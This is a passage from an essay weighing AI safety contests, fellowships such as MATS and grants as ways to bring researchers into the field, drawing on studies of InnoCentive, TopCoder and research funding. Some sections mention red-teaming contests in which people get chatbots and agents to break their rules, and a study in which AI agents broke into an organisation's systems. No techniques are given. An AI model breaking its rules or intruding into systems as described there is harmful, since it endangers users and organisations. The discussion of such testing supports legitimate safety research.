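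Gray Swan hired at least one contestant, Kameron Bettridge, who was a security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment when he entered an Arena contest. A Gray Swan profile, which uses only his first name and his alias, records 924 successful attacks, which tied him for first, though he placed fourth on speed. By then he was working as a red-team engineer at Gray Swan alongside his job at Blizzard. According to Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*, he was 23 and had earned about $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. That is less than $10 a challenge, so money can't have been his main reason for taking part.

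Bettridge's story differs from most of the successes that contest organisers describe. Turner had already won an internship and Tice was already planning to change careers, but Bettridge told Forbes that he had never fully supported AI and at first enjoyed watching the models fail. He later came to think the testing was important. This is good evidence that a contest can interest someone who wasn't looking for a way into the field. He was also an experienced professional, the kind of person that people in the field say it lacks.

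On the other hand, he kept his job at Blizzard. His work for Gray Swan is close to what he already did, but on a new kind of software, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as AI safety research. One hire from a platform with thousands of users is also weak evidence of anyone else's chances.

A red-teaming contest is an unusually good work sample for a red-teaming job because the tasks are so similar, whereas an ELK entry showed only part of what a researcher does. But someone must decide what to measure before a contest can have a score, and that decision is a large part of research. A high score doesn't show whether the player could choose a worthwhile question, explain a result to a sceptical colleague or supervise anybody. Those abilities are closer to the skills Teichman's interviewees found scarce.

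A winner's written account can include some of what the score leaves out. The grand prize winner of a later DEF CON contest described the experience in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, on the blog of CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Entrants were asked to find major flaws that the model's documentation had missed, and the prize was for the best single submission, so a long list of small successes would not have won.

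Government institutes have also supported these contests, but they seem more interested in the data than in the contestants. Gray Swan reported that the US AI Safety Institute helped the UK institute judge the spring 2025 contest. The US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since partnered with Gray Swan and the UK institute on another large contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as a valuable way to assess how well AI systems withstand attack. It is not clear whether either government has hired anyone it found through the contests.

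The demand for human testers may not last. In December 2025, Gray Swan published a study with Stanford in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human security professionals at breaking into a real organisation's systems, at a fraction of the cost. If the same is true of attacks on AI models, the next person to top the Arena may be whoever builds the best agent. Building agents is also a useful skill, but it suits a different sort of person from someone who enjoys talking a chatbot into breaking its rules.

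### The Alignment Research Center tries a leaderboard

The Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest, on predicting a random network's output, had different aims from the ELK contest. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists two aims, finding better methods and learning how much AI models can contribute to a problem with a clear score, and doesn't mention hiring. The first phase offered $50,000 in prizes and the second $100,000. AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, planned to give $80,000 of the second phase's prizes to the three best-scoring entries and $20,000 to the entry that did most for the center's research.

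The contest attracted people from far away whom the organisers did not know. One entrant in Ukraine asked on the forum how winners there would be paid, because the rules gave them 14 days to return documents that could take longer to obtain. The organisers replied, under AIcrowd's post *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, that winners would receive a bank transfer in dollars, and that people living in places under comprehensive sanctions could compete and keep their rank but not collect a prize. Another entrant, jamesrahenry, wrote a newsletter post explaining the problem and the center to general readers.

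There is no good count of how many people entered. After the first phase, an entrant who surveyed the published methods noted in *A technique census of Phase 1* that another entrant had looked through 1,405 graded submissions, 864 of which beat their own. A team could submit up to 50 times a day, so far fewer people may have entered.

The first phase also showed how contestants who pursue a high score can move away from what the sponsor wants. The center hoped for methods that work out the answer from the network's structure, but the best entries tended to run the network on samples, the approach the center hoped to beat. For the second phase, the organisers changed the network's shape to give structural methods a better chance. They also banned any computation their software couldn't count, after some first-phase contestants had studied the scoring system nearly as closely as the mathematics.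 Those contestants weren't necessarily doing anything wrong, since the leaderboard rewarded this. People who are good at raising a leaderboard score will do well in contests on almost any subject.

The scores also gave the leaders a reason not to publish their methods. At the time of the census, those with the most accurate entries had published nothing about how they worked, and even the people who wrote up their methods left some parts out. According to the census, "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". Entrants in the ELK contest had to explain their ideas to win anything, so judges could see how they reasoned. A leaderboard score doesn't show whether entrants understand why their entries work.

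Contest rankings tell employers less about entrants now that AI can do so much of the work, and very little about those who relied on it for most of their entry. One entrant wrote on the forum that AI tools "did the bulk of the work" and described themselves as "kind of worthless" during the first phase. The entrant wished they had understood the concepts well enough to suggest something the models hadn't.

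The Alignment Research Center awards its contribution prizes at its own discretion, mainly for what a method teaches it, so they depend on the kind of judging that scores were supposed to replace. They are still the better part of the contest for finding researchers, because someone looking for a colleague would learn more from a full paper than from a top score. By mid-August, seven entrants or teams had posted full papers on the forum, one with a 115-page appendix, and were correcting one another's results in public.

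## Evidence from contests and awards in other fields

Unlike most organisers of AI safety contests, some companies and research funders in other fields kept records on everyone who entered or applied, and let researchers compare the winners with the losers.

### Outsiders on InnoCentive

InnoCentive is a website where companies post scientific problems, most of which their own laboratories have failed to solve, and offer a fixed prize for a solution. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) covers 166 of these problems, with prizes averaging about $30,000. On average, about 240 people read a problem in full and ten submitted solutions. Across all the problems, 993 people submitted solutions, 59 of them won, and the companies got answers to 49 of the problems.

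Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for hours worked, familiarity with similar problems and people's choice of whether to submit, Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated that each additional point on this scale raised the probability of winning by 3.3%, and that being a woman raised it by 23.4%. Both figures appear to be in percentage points, judging by the coefficients.

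The proposed explanation is that specialists tend to try their own field's methods, so if those methods fail for one specialist, they will probably fail for another. Someone from another field may see the problem as a kind they already know how to solve. For example, one company's researchers couldn't work out the toxicological significance of a pathology they had noticed, even with help from outside specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her field. Jeppesen and Lakhani counted women as social outsiders, because science has often excluded them from its central positions, and argued that being a social outsider can also lead to fresh approaches. They also offered a simpler explanation. Women who read a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution, so those who did may have been surer that they had a good one.

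The result for women looks fragile. Among everyone who submitted, 9 of 113 women won (8.0%), compared with 50 of 880 men (5.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large estimate comes from the survey, in which 7 of the 32 women had won. The result for distance is not very secure either. It lost statistical significance (p = 0.11) when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. They attributed this to the smaller sample.

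These solvers were also outsiders only in a mild sense. Of those surveyed, 65% had doctorates, and the average distance rating was 2.9, where 4 meant the problem was at the boundary of the solver's expertise. People who knew nothing relevant presumably didn't submit. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspected that the advantage of being an outsider would reverse for people too far from the problem.

Outsiders can have the same advantage in AI safety only if judges can recognise a good answer from a stranger. InnoCentive's staff helped each company write a two- or three-page statement of the problem, including the criteria for success, and the company's scientists judged solutions without knowing who had sent them. The ELK contest partly met this condition, since a proposal could win by surviving every published counterexample, but its description of the problem was far longer. Scored safety contests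 meet the condition better than essay contests, where judges may mistake an unfamiliar method for ignorance of the subject or be more lenient with an entrant whose name they recognise.

Someone must also have most of an answer already. Nearly three-quarters of InnoCentive's winners said they had built at least partly on existing solutions, their own or other people's. Economists could do the same in the Open Philanthropy contest because their field already had a theory of interest rates. It is much less clear that any other field has a method for making an AI report what it knows.

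Even if both conditions hold, the result is only about whether problems get solved. Nothing in the study suggests that the crystallographer moved into toxicology. InnoCentive kept companies and solvers anonymous to each other until the company had picked a winner. Most winners (87.5%) had only one successful submission. An outsider whose methods fit one problem may have little to offer on the next, which is a drawback for a field that wants new researchers, though not for a company buying a solution.

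### How rivals affect effort

TopCoder runs online programming contests. In its regular algorithm contests, entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their answers. The company divided entrants into "rooms" of at most 20 people, who competed mainly against each other. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, compared rooms that had the same problem but different numbers of contestants, often because some people who registered didn't turn up. The comparison covers 9,661 combinations of room and problem from 2001 to 2007 and adjusts for contestants' past ratings.

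Each additional contestant lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points. The mean score was 283, so going from 15 contestants to 20 lowered scores by about 8%. Scores fell by a similar amount in contests with no cash prize, probably because members cared about their public ratings, which some large technology companies encouraged job applicants to get.

The best score hardly changed with the size of the room, because a larger room is also more likely to include someone who does exceptionally well. A sponsor that wants one good program therefore loses little by letting everyone in, but one looking for people to recruit has more reason to worry about large rooms, since it also wants to see what the other 19 entrants can do.

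An invented example shows why rivals affect people differently. Ana, Ben and Cal are each considering a separate contest that pays $1,000 for the best entry. Each could improve their entry by working an extra weekend, but values that free time at $150. Ben's ordinary work is better than 60% of what rivals produce, and the extra weekend would make it better than 80%. Against two rivals, the weekend would raise his chance of winning from 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. That increase is worth $280, so he works. Against ten rivals, it would raise his chance from 0.6% to 10.7%, which is worth only $101, so he takes the weekend off.

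| Entrant | Share of rivals beaten, without and with the weekend | Value of the weekend against two rivals | Value against ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95%, 99% | $78 | $306 |
| Ben | 60%, 80% | $280 | $101 |
| Cal | 20%, 30% | $50 | Almost nothing |

Ana does the opposite. She takes the weekend off against two rivals because she will probably beat them anyway, but she works through it against ten because there is a good chance that one of them would beat her ordinary work. Korpeoglu (2015), a dissertation on contests, describes the same incentive, in which more entrants raise the expected performance of the runner-up, so anyone who wants to win must work harder. Cal's chances are too poor in either contest to make working the weekend worthwhile.

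One very strong rival can discourage Ben. Suppose he faces two ordinary rivals and a star who always beats his ordinary work and beats his best work nine times in ten. The extra weekend is then worth only $64 to him. The example ignores that his rivals would also adjust their effort, but it roughly matches what later research found.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016), in *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, studied 2,775 individual contestants in 755 software contests that assigned people to groups at random. Most contestants did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, extra rivals hardly affected the least skilled. The effect became more negative as skill rose, then reversed near the top. Boudreau, Lakhani and colleagues, in *Field evidence on individual behavior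 & performance in rank-order tournaments*, cite earlier research in which people performed worse on average when a superstar was competing.

So the discouragement effect may be strongest among people who are good but not outstanding. In a safety contest, these could include the capable programmers and doctoral students whom organisers most want to attract. A complete beginner who enters out of curiosity may not care how many experts are competing.

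TopCoder's data provide only limited evidence about newcomers. The 2011 analysis covers only the upper division, and the company put newcomers in the lower one. It also covers only people who turned up, and they had committed little more than an hour. Someone considering a month's work on an alignment proposal can avoid all of that work by not entering, so in safety contests discouragement probably reduces the number of entries more than the effort put into each one.

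The effect of extra rivals also depended on the type of problem. When a problem drew on a single area, such as geometry, each extra rival lowered the average contestant's score by about 8 points. When it combined several areas, so that the right approach was less obvious, the drop was about 2 points, and the best score in the room rose slightly with each extra rival. Alignment research is much more uncertain than any 75-minute programming problem. If the pattern extends to alignment research, a large open contest is a sensible way to look for a breakthrough, and rivals should discourage entrants less than they do at TopCoder.

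However, that depends on what entrants know about their rivals. TopCoder contestants could see everyone in their room, colour-coded by skill. People considering the Alignment Prize mostly had the previous round's winners to go by, which would have made them too pessimistic about their chances. Subjective judging adds to the problem because newcomers can't test whether their entries are any good. Publishing some ordinary losing entries, with permission, might help.

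### Narrow winners and narrow losers

The Netherlands has unusually good records of what happens to people who just miss an award. Its research council gives €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. Reviewers score the proposals, and only applicants above a cutoff receive money. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses a regression discontinuity design to compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers, whose scores were almost identical.

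| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Were full professors in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, applicants who had narrowly won a grant had received about €180,000 more in funding than those who had narrowly missed one, not counting the original grant. Sociologists call this kind of self-reinforcing success the Matthew effect. But winning hadn't led the applicants to publish more or receive more citations.

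The figures in the table suggest two reasons why winning one grant made winning the next more likely, even though the two groups started out nearly equal. First, narrow losers seem to have been less likely to apply again, although they were no more likely to have left academia or the country. If they had applied for mid-career grants as often as the narrow winners, with the same success rate as before, about 15% of them would have won one instead of 10%. Second, winners who applied again did better. About 44% of them got a mid-career grant, compared with 25% of the losers who applied. This may be because reviewers were impressed by the first grant or because it gave the winners time to write a stronger proposal.

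A larger replication found a much smaller effect. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, examined 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among people close to the funding line, 20% of those who won an early grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 18% of those who lost. Most of these programmes had no strict cutoff, so the comparison is less clean than the Dutch one. Using a statistical model of all applicants, they estimated that an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and 29% after losing. They found no sign that reviewers gave earlier winners higher scores. The Dutch finding that winners are more likely to apply again therefore seems fairly general, but the tendency of reviewers to favour past winners may not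 be.

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council, half of whom received an award. The winners later received more research funding than the losers but, overall, didn't publish more or get cited more. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. In interviews, women valued the protected time and maternity policies that came with the awards. This study is weaker evidence of cause and effect because it compared winners and losers with similar recorded characteristics, and the winners may have been better in ways nobody recorded.

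Some earlier research suggested that a narrow loss could even help. Among people who applied again, those who had lost the first time had published more highly cited work in the meantime than those who had won. Traag and colleagues found this too, but thought the most likely reason was that losers tend to try again only if their work is going well. If entrants who return after losing a contest do well, organisers could likewise conclude that losing helped them, when it may only be that the others gave up.

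It isn't clear how far any of this applies to AI safety contests. The Dutch grants could pay for years of research, while even the largest ELK award was $20,000. If narrow winners got ahead because the grant gave them time for research, most contest prizes are too small to do the same. If they got ahead because of the prestige, a contest prize would help in the same way only if employers and funders heard about it and respected it. In such a small field they probably would hear about it, but the prize would add little if they already knew the winner, as they may.

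Narrow winners can be compared with narrow losers even when judging is subjective, since the Dutch reviewers also relied on judgement. But if safety judges tend to favour people they know, the narrow winners will have better contacts than the narrow losers, and might have done better even without the prize.

The applicants in all these studies were also already trained researchers, so the results are about who stays and advances in a profession. The finding most relevant to recruitment is that people who lose are less likely to try again. A first rejection could matter more for newcomers to AI safety, since many have another career to go back to. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that those who narrowly missed out don't conclude they have no chance. Contest organisers who have already ranked the entries could do this by email.

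## What prize money buys compared with training programmes and grants

Contests look cheap compared with other ways of gaining researchers because most entrants are never paid. The table shows prize money per entry for five contests. The total for the AI Alignment Awards includes $5,000 for honourable mentions.

| Contest | Prize money | Entries | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $55,000 | 99 | $556 |
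| AI Alignment Awards | $66,000 | 118 | $559 |
| AI Alignment Prize | $60,000 | 99 | $606 |
| ELK contest | $274,000 | 197 | $1,391 |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | 135 | $1,667 |

These figures leave out the time of the judges, who in AI safety are often researchers with other work to do. If the Alignment Research Center spent an hour on each ELK proposal, judging took about five weeks of full-time work at an organisation that had two researchers. The figures also leave out the entrants' time. If each proposal took 20 hours, ELK entrants spent nearly 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The funder doesn't pay for time spent on proposals that win nothing, but some of that time would presumably have gone to a thesis or another alignment project.

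The most important missing information is whether anyone joined the field. The Alignment Prize cost $15,000 for each of the four winners who seem most likely to have been newcomers, and it probably didn't bring all four into the field.

### The cost and record of MATS

MATS, the fellowship that Sam Marks and Hoagy Cunningham attended after the ELK contest, pays people to do research under a mentor for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in an appeal to donors for its 2026 programmes. The same money would pay for 73 entries to the AI Alignment Awards.

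The true cost may now be higher. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, or $19,200 over three months, plus housing, meals and travel. It also offers up to $8,000 a month for computing, or up to $16,000 in technical tracks. A technical fellow who used the whole allowance would cost $67,200, excluding housing, meals and travel. Fellows can also apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants succeed. An extension adds about $46,000 to $92,000 in stipends.

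No contest has a record like that of MATS, which had 631 alumni by August 2026. According to its winter announcement, 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded active AI safety start-ups.

However, MATS chooses people who are likely to succeed without it. In 2022 its organisers wanted applicants with research experience and "strong motivation to pursue a career in AI alignment research" (*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*). The programme has since become much harder to enter. An unsigned analysis of its selection data, apparently by MATS (2026), reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 120 received offers and another 63 or so went on a waiting list. If most of those 63 are working in AI safety in two years, the 75% figure will be much weaker evidence of the programme's effect.

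Alumni's own accounts are more encouraging. In 2024, MATS surveyed everyone from its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research in a job, in an internship or independently. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share would be 36%. Among respondents who had published alignment research, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though this figure combines two rather different answers.

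The survey is better evidence of what the money bought. Seventy-two per cent of alumni said that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Thirty per cent said they would have come without a stipend. In a later survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked how the programme had helped. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A prize can improve a résumé, and its winner may meet a few people, but a judge who has read one entry can't write the sort of reference that a supervisor can after 12 weeks.

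### Application questions as work samples

Applicants to MATS in 2022 more or less had to enter a small contest. Each mentor for the summer programme wrote questions that would be enough to identify people they would be happy to supervise. For the following winter's programme, SERI, the Stanford student initiative that co-ran MATS, warned that some questions could be quite hard. It assessed the answers together with applicants' previous research.

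The answers and the contest entries also often had the same readers. Five of the 17 mentors that winter had won money in the Alignment Prize or the ELK contest, and all three final judges of the AI Alignment Awards were mentors. But a good answer led to supervision and up to $22,000 in stipends, instead of the payment and perhaps an email that followed a good contest entry.

MATS has since collected data on how well such tests work. In three separate cohorts, a standard coding test predicted whom MATS admitted but not how highly mentors later rated them. The full application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. This understates what the tests can do, since MATS has ratings only for the people it accepted, who had all done fairly well. Still, a single contest entry contains less information than a full application, so it is probably a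 worse guide for hiring.

Some streams in summer 2026 also used a test of research taste, in which applicants assess an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top tier as people they wanted, compared with 12% of those in the bottom tier. The test agreed to some extent with the mentors' judgement, but it is too early to know whether it predicts good research. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI, and their average score was nearly identical to the top tier's.

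The analysis also found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. That may be sensible, because those referees know what the work involves. But an able person who knows nobody in the field can't get such a reference, and entering a contest doesn't require one.

### Grants that attract people from other fields

Grants can also bring in newcomers. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The institute's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject and said that the problem would need researchers who might never have considered it.

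The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It put the total funding at £27 million, which works out to an average of £450,000 a project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

Some of the money went to people already well known for their work on AI risk, such as the group around Yoshua Bengio. But the institute also funded Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. They will apply these ideas to the control of AI systems. The Open Philanthropy contest also attracted economists, but most of those who won were doctoral students or early in their careers. A $50,000 prize is unlikely to make a senior professor change what a research group does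 for two years. A large grant might, because it lets the professor hire people before there are any results. If the field is short of senior people who can supervise others, a grant like this probably does more to fix the shortage than any contest so far.

The institute counted the institutions and countries of the 800 applicants, which is more than most contest organisers do, but it didn't report how many had worked on alignment before.

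Grant programmes can be as irregular as prizes. When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards, it expected to open another round that summer. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants, which may not suit everyone who enters contests. The institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 a project, but only to researchers at eligible universities and non-profits. It asks for work that would not happen without the money, a condition that Christiano refused to attach to the Alignment Prize. A grant-maker can apply this condition slightly more easily, since the work usually hasn't been done yet.

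### How people say they entered the field

If contests were a common way into AI safety, people in the field should mention them. The best recent evidence is a 2023 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Asya published part of the survey in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*.

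| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

No contest appears in the published results, which list influences that as few as five people named. Respondents wrote their own answers, so they could have mentioned a contest, but nobody prompted them to.

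This result counts against contests, but less than it appears to. Only six people named MATS, which was about two years old and had few alumni, and most of the contests were just as new or hadn't happened yet. The survey also covered more than AI safety. Respondents named only their four strongest influences, so they might have left out a contest that finally got them to spend a weekend on a problem they had been reading about for years. The funder partly wanted to evaluate its own grants, so it may have approached many people who had been through the programmes it paid for.

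Asya also collected more recent stories from people whose work she admired. One is about "Gabe", evidently Gabriel Wu, who came second in the Berkeley distillation contest. As a new student at Harvard, he received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, and joined a group that met weekly in a dining hall. He went to a long workshop in California and a research bootcamp, interned at Redwood Research, ran Harvard's AI safety group and eventually joined OpenAI. The summary of his story, which an AI model wrote from his account, doesn't mention the contest. The model may have left out some details, but the contest can't have been prominent in his account.

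In several of the other stories, the turning point was a conversation, such as one with a researcher at a retreat who then suggested a job or a programme. Asya thinks that events, especially in-person ones, often lead people to seriously consider changing careers after years of following the subject online. She adds that an event doesn't have to be exceptionally good to do this.

### Who can afford to try for a prize

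Contests can still reach people whom fellowships miss. MATS accepts exceptional candidates remotely but prefers fellows to spend the 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. A programmer in Nairobi with a job and two children can't easily do that, but could enter most contests from home. Contests don't have to require a degree or a reference, and they can usually pay winners in any country that isn't under sanctions.

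A prize funder also pays only for results, so the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize kept more than three-quarters of the money they had offered.

But entrants bear the risk that the funder avoids. Suppose the programmer enters four contests a year, each with a one in ten chance of winning $10,000. She would win $4,000 a year on average, but nothing in about two years out of three. If she had savings or a well-paid partner, she could treat this as an interesting hobby, but otherwise she would be foolish to give up paid work for it. So even a contest that ignores credentials will tend to attract people who can afford to win nothing.

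In 2022, the organisers of MATS believed that many people could become alignment researchers but were held back by mundane obstacles, including unstable finances and a low tolerance for risk. But a commenter on their announcement worried that risk-averse students would not apply, because MATS promised the funded summer only to those who did well in a two-week trial. Participants received $6,000 for the trial and the training before it, which is far better terms than most contests offer.

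Applying to a fellowship is unpaid work too, and most MATS applicants get nothing for it, but it can take less time than entering a contest. MATS tells people to set aside a few hours for the first stage, and those who get further may face a coding test of three to five hours and then interviews. An ELK proposal could take 20 or 30 hours.

Prizes are an even worse way to support someone who has already decided to do the work full-time. One MATS graduate, who had spent years applying for AI safety jobs, wrote in the 2024 survey that short-term grants had proved too stressful. Prizes would be more stressful, since a grant is paid before the work is done and a prize is paid afterwards, only to the winners. Prizes also don't come with a supervisor. Another graduate described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that the connections from the programme had made a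 great difference.

Better rules could deal with some of this. Regular rounds, like Apart's, give people who lose a reason to improve their work and come back. MATS gets the same benefit by letting people reapply, and it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. But regular rounds would not make a contestant's income reliable unless the prizes were much larger or the competition much weaker.

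Small awards for good attempts would help more. A funder with $100,000 could give five prizes of $10,000 and a hundred of $500 instead of ten prizes of $10,000. For 20 hours' work, $500 is $25 an hour, which is not generous but is much better than nothing. But organisers would have to question entrants before paying them, to check that an AI model hadn't done all the work, and a hundred conversations would take much of someone's month.

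Paying for travel is probably the most promising change. If in-person meetings affect careers as much as Asya believes, two weeks among researchers in Berkeley or London could help a newcomer more than a cash prize of the same value. The University of Pennsylvania student who worked on ELK in Berkeley entered the field without winning anything. Organisers could also offer the trip to promising entrants who don't win, although it would not suit the programmer with two children.

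### How many researchers a $100,000 contest would need to find

At $40,800 each, $100,000 pays for about 2.5 additional MATS fellows. If 75% of them end up working in AI safety, that makes about 1.8 people. If none of them would have entered the field without MATS, the contest would have to bring in 1.8 new researchers to match it. That assumption plainly overstates MATS's effect, so the contest could match it with fewer.

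Nobody knows the right discount. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses a cautious one for BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. (The figure of 1,000 is itself surprising, because McAleese estimated that only about 1,100 people worked in the whole field in 2025. Either the field has grown very quickly or the two are counting different jobs.)

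The table shows how many additional researchers a $100,000 contest would need to produce under different assumptions. The last column uses the cost of a technical fellow who spends the full computing allowance.

| Share of placed fellows who would not otherwise have joined | Needed if a fellow costs $40,800 | Needed if a fellow costs $67,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
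| 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

On the middle row's assumptions and at the lower cost, the contest has to bring in about one person who would not otherwise have joined the field. A contest with $100,000 in prizes would attract about 180 entries at the AI Alignment Awards' rate, or 72 at the ELK contest's rate. One success among either number of entries does not sound unreasonable. On the same assumptions, though, the whole ELK contest cost enough to need 2.5 such people, and it is hard to name even one with confidence.

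The calculation favours MATS by assuming that an extra fellow is as likely to stay in the field as an average one. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one reader argued that the extra person a programme admits when it gets more money would usually be its weakest. Another replied that programmes can't rank applicants by ability and admit them in order. MATS's data support the reply, since its applications are weak predictors of how well fellows will do. With 2,200 applicants, MATS can probably expand a good deal before the quality of its fellows falls much.

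In other respects, the calculation favours contests, because it leaves out the cost of running them and counts a newcomer who has written one good entry as equal to someone who has completed 12 weeks of supervised research. Contests may also use more experts' time. Judging 180 entries at half an hour each would take 90 hours. In 2022, MATS mentors met each fellow for one or two hours a week, so 2.5 fellows would need 30 to 60 hours over 12 weeks, plus the time it took to choose them. If experienced researchers' time is scarcer than money, as MATS's organisers believed in 2022, this is a serious disadvantage for a large contest with expert judges.

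Contests may also support training programmes rather than compete with them. In a discussion of what it costs to produce a researcher, Sam Holton agreed that programmes at different stages can't be cleanly compared on cost, because they complement each other. According to the MATS analysis, the pool of applicants limits the quality of each cohort more than the selection method does. A contest that persuaded a few outstanding people to apply could therefore improve a fellowship without adding places. The gain would be the difference in quality between those people and the applicants they displaced.

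Sam Marks, who went from the ELK contest to MATS, may be an example. At least two organisations helped pay for him to become an alignment researcher, and each could count him as a success.
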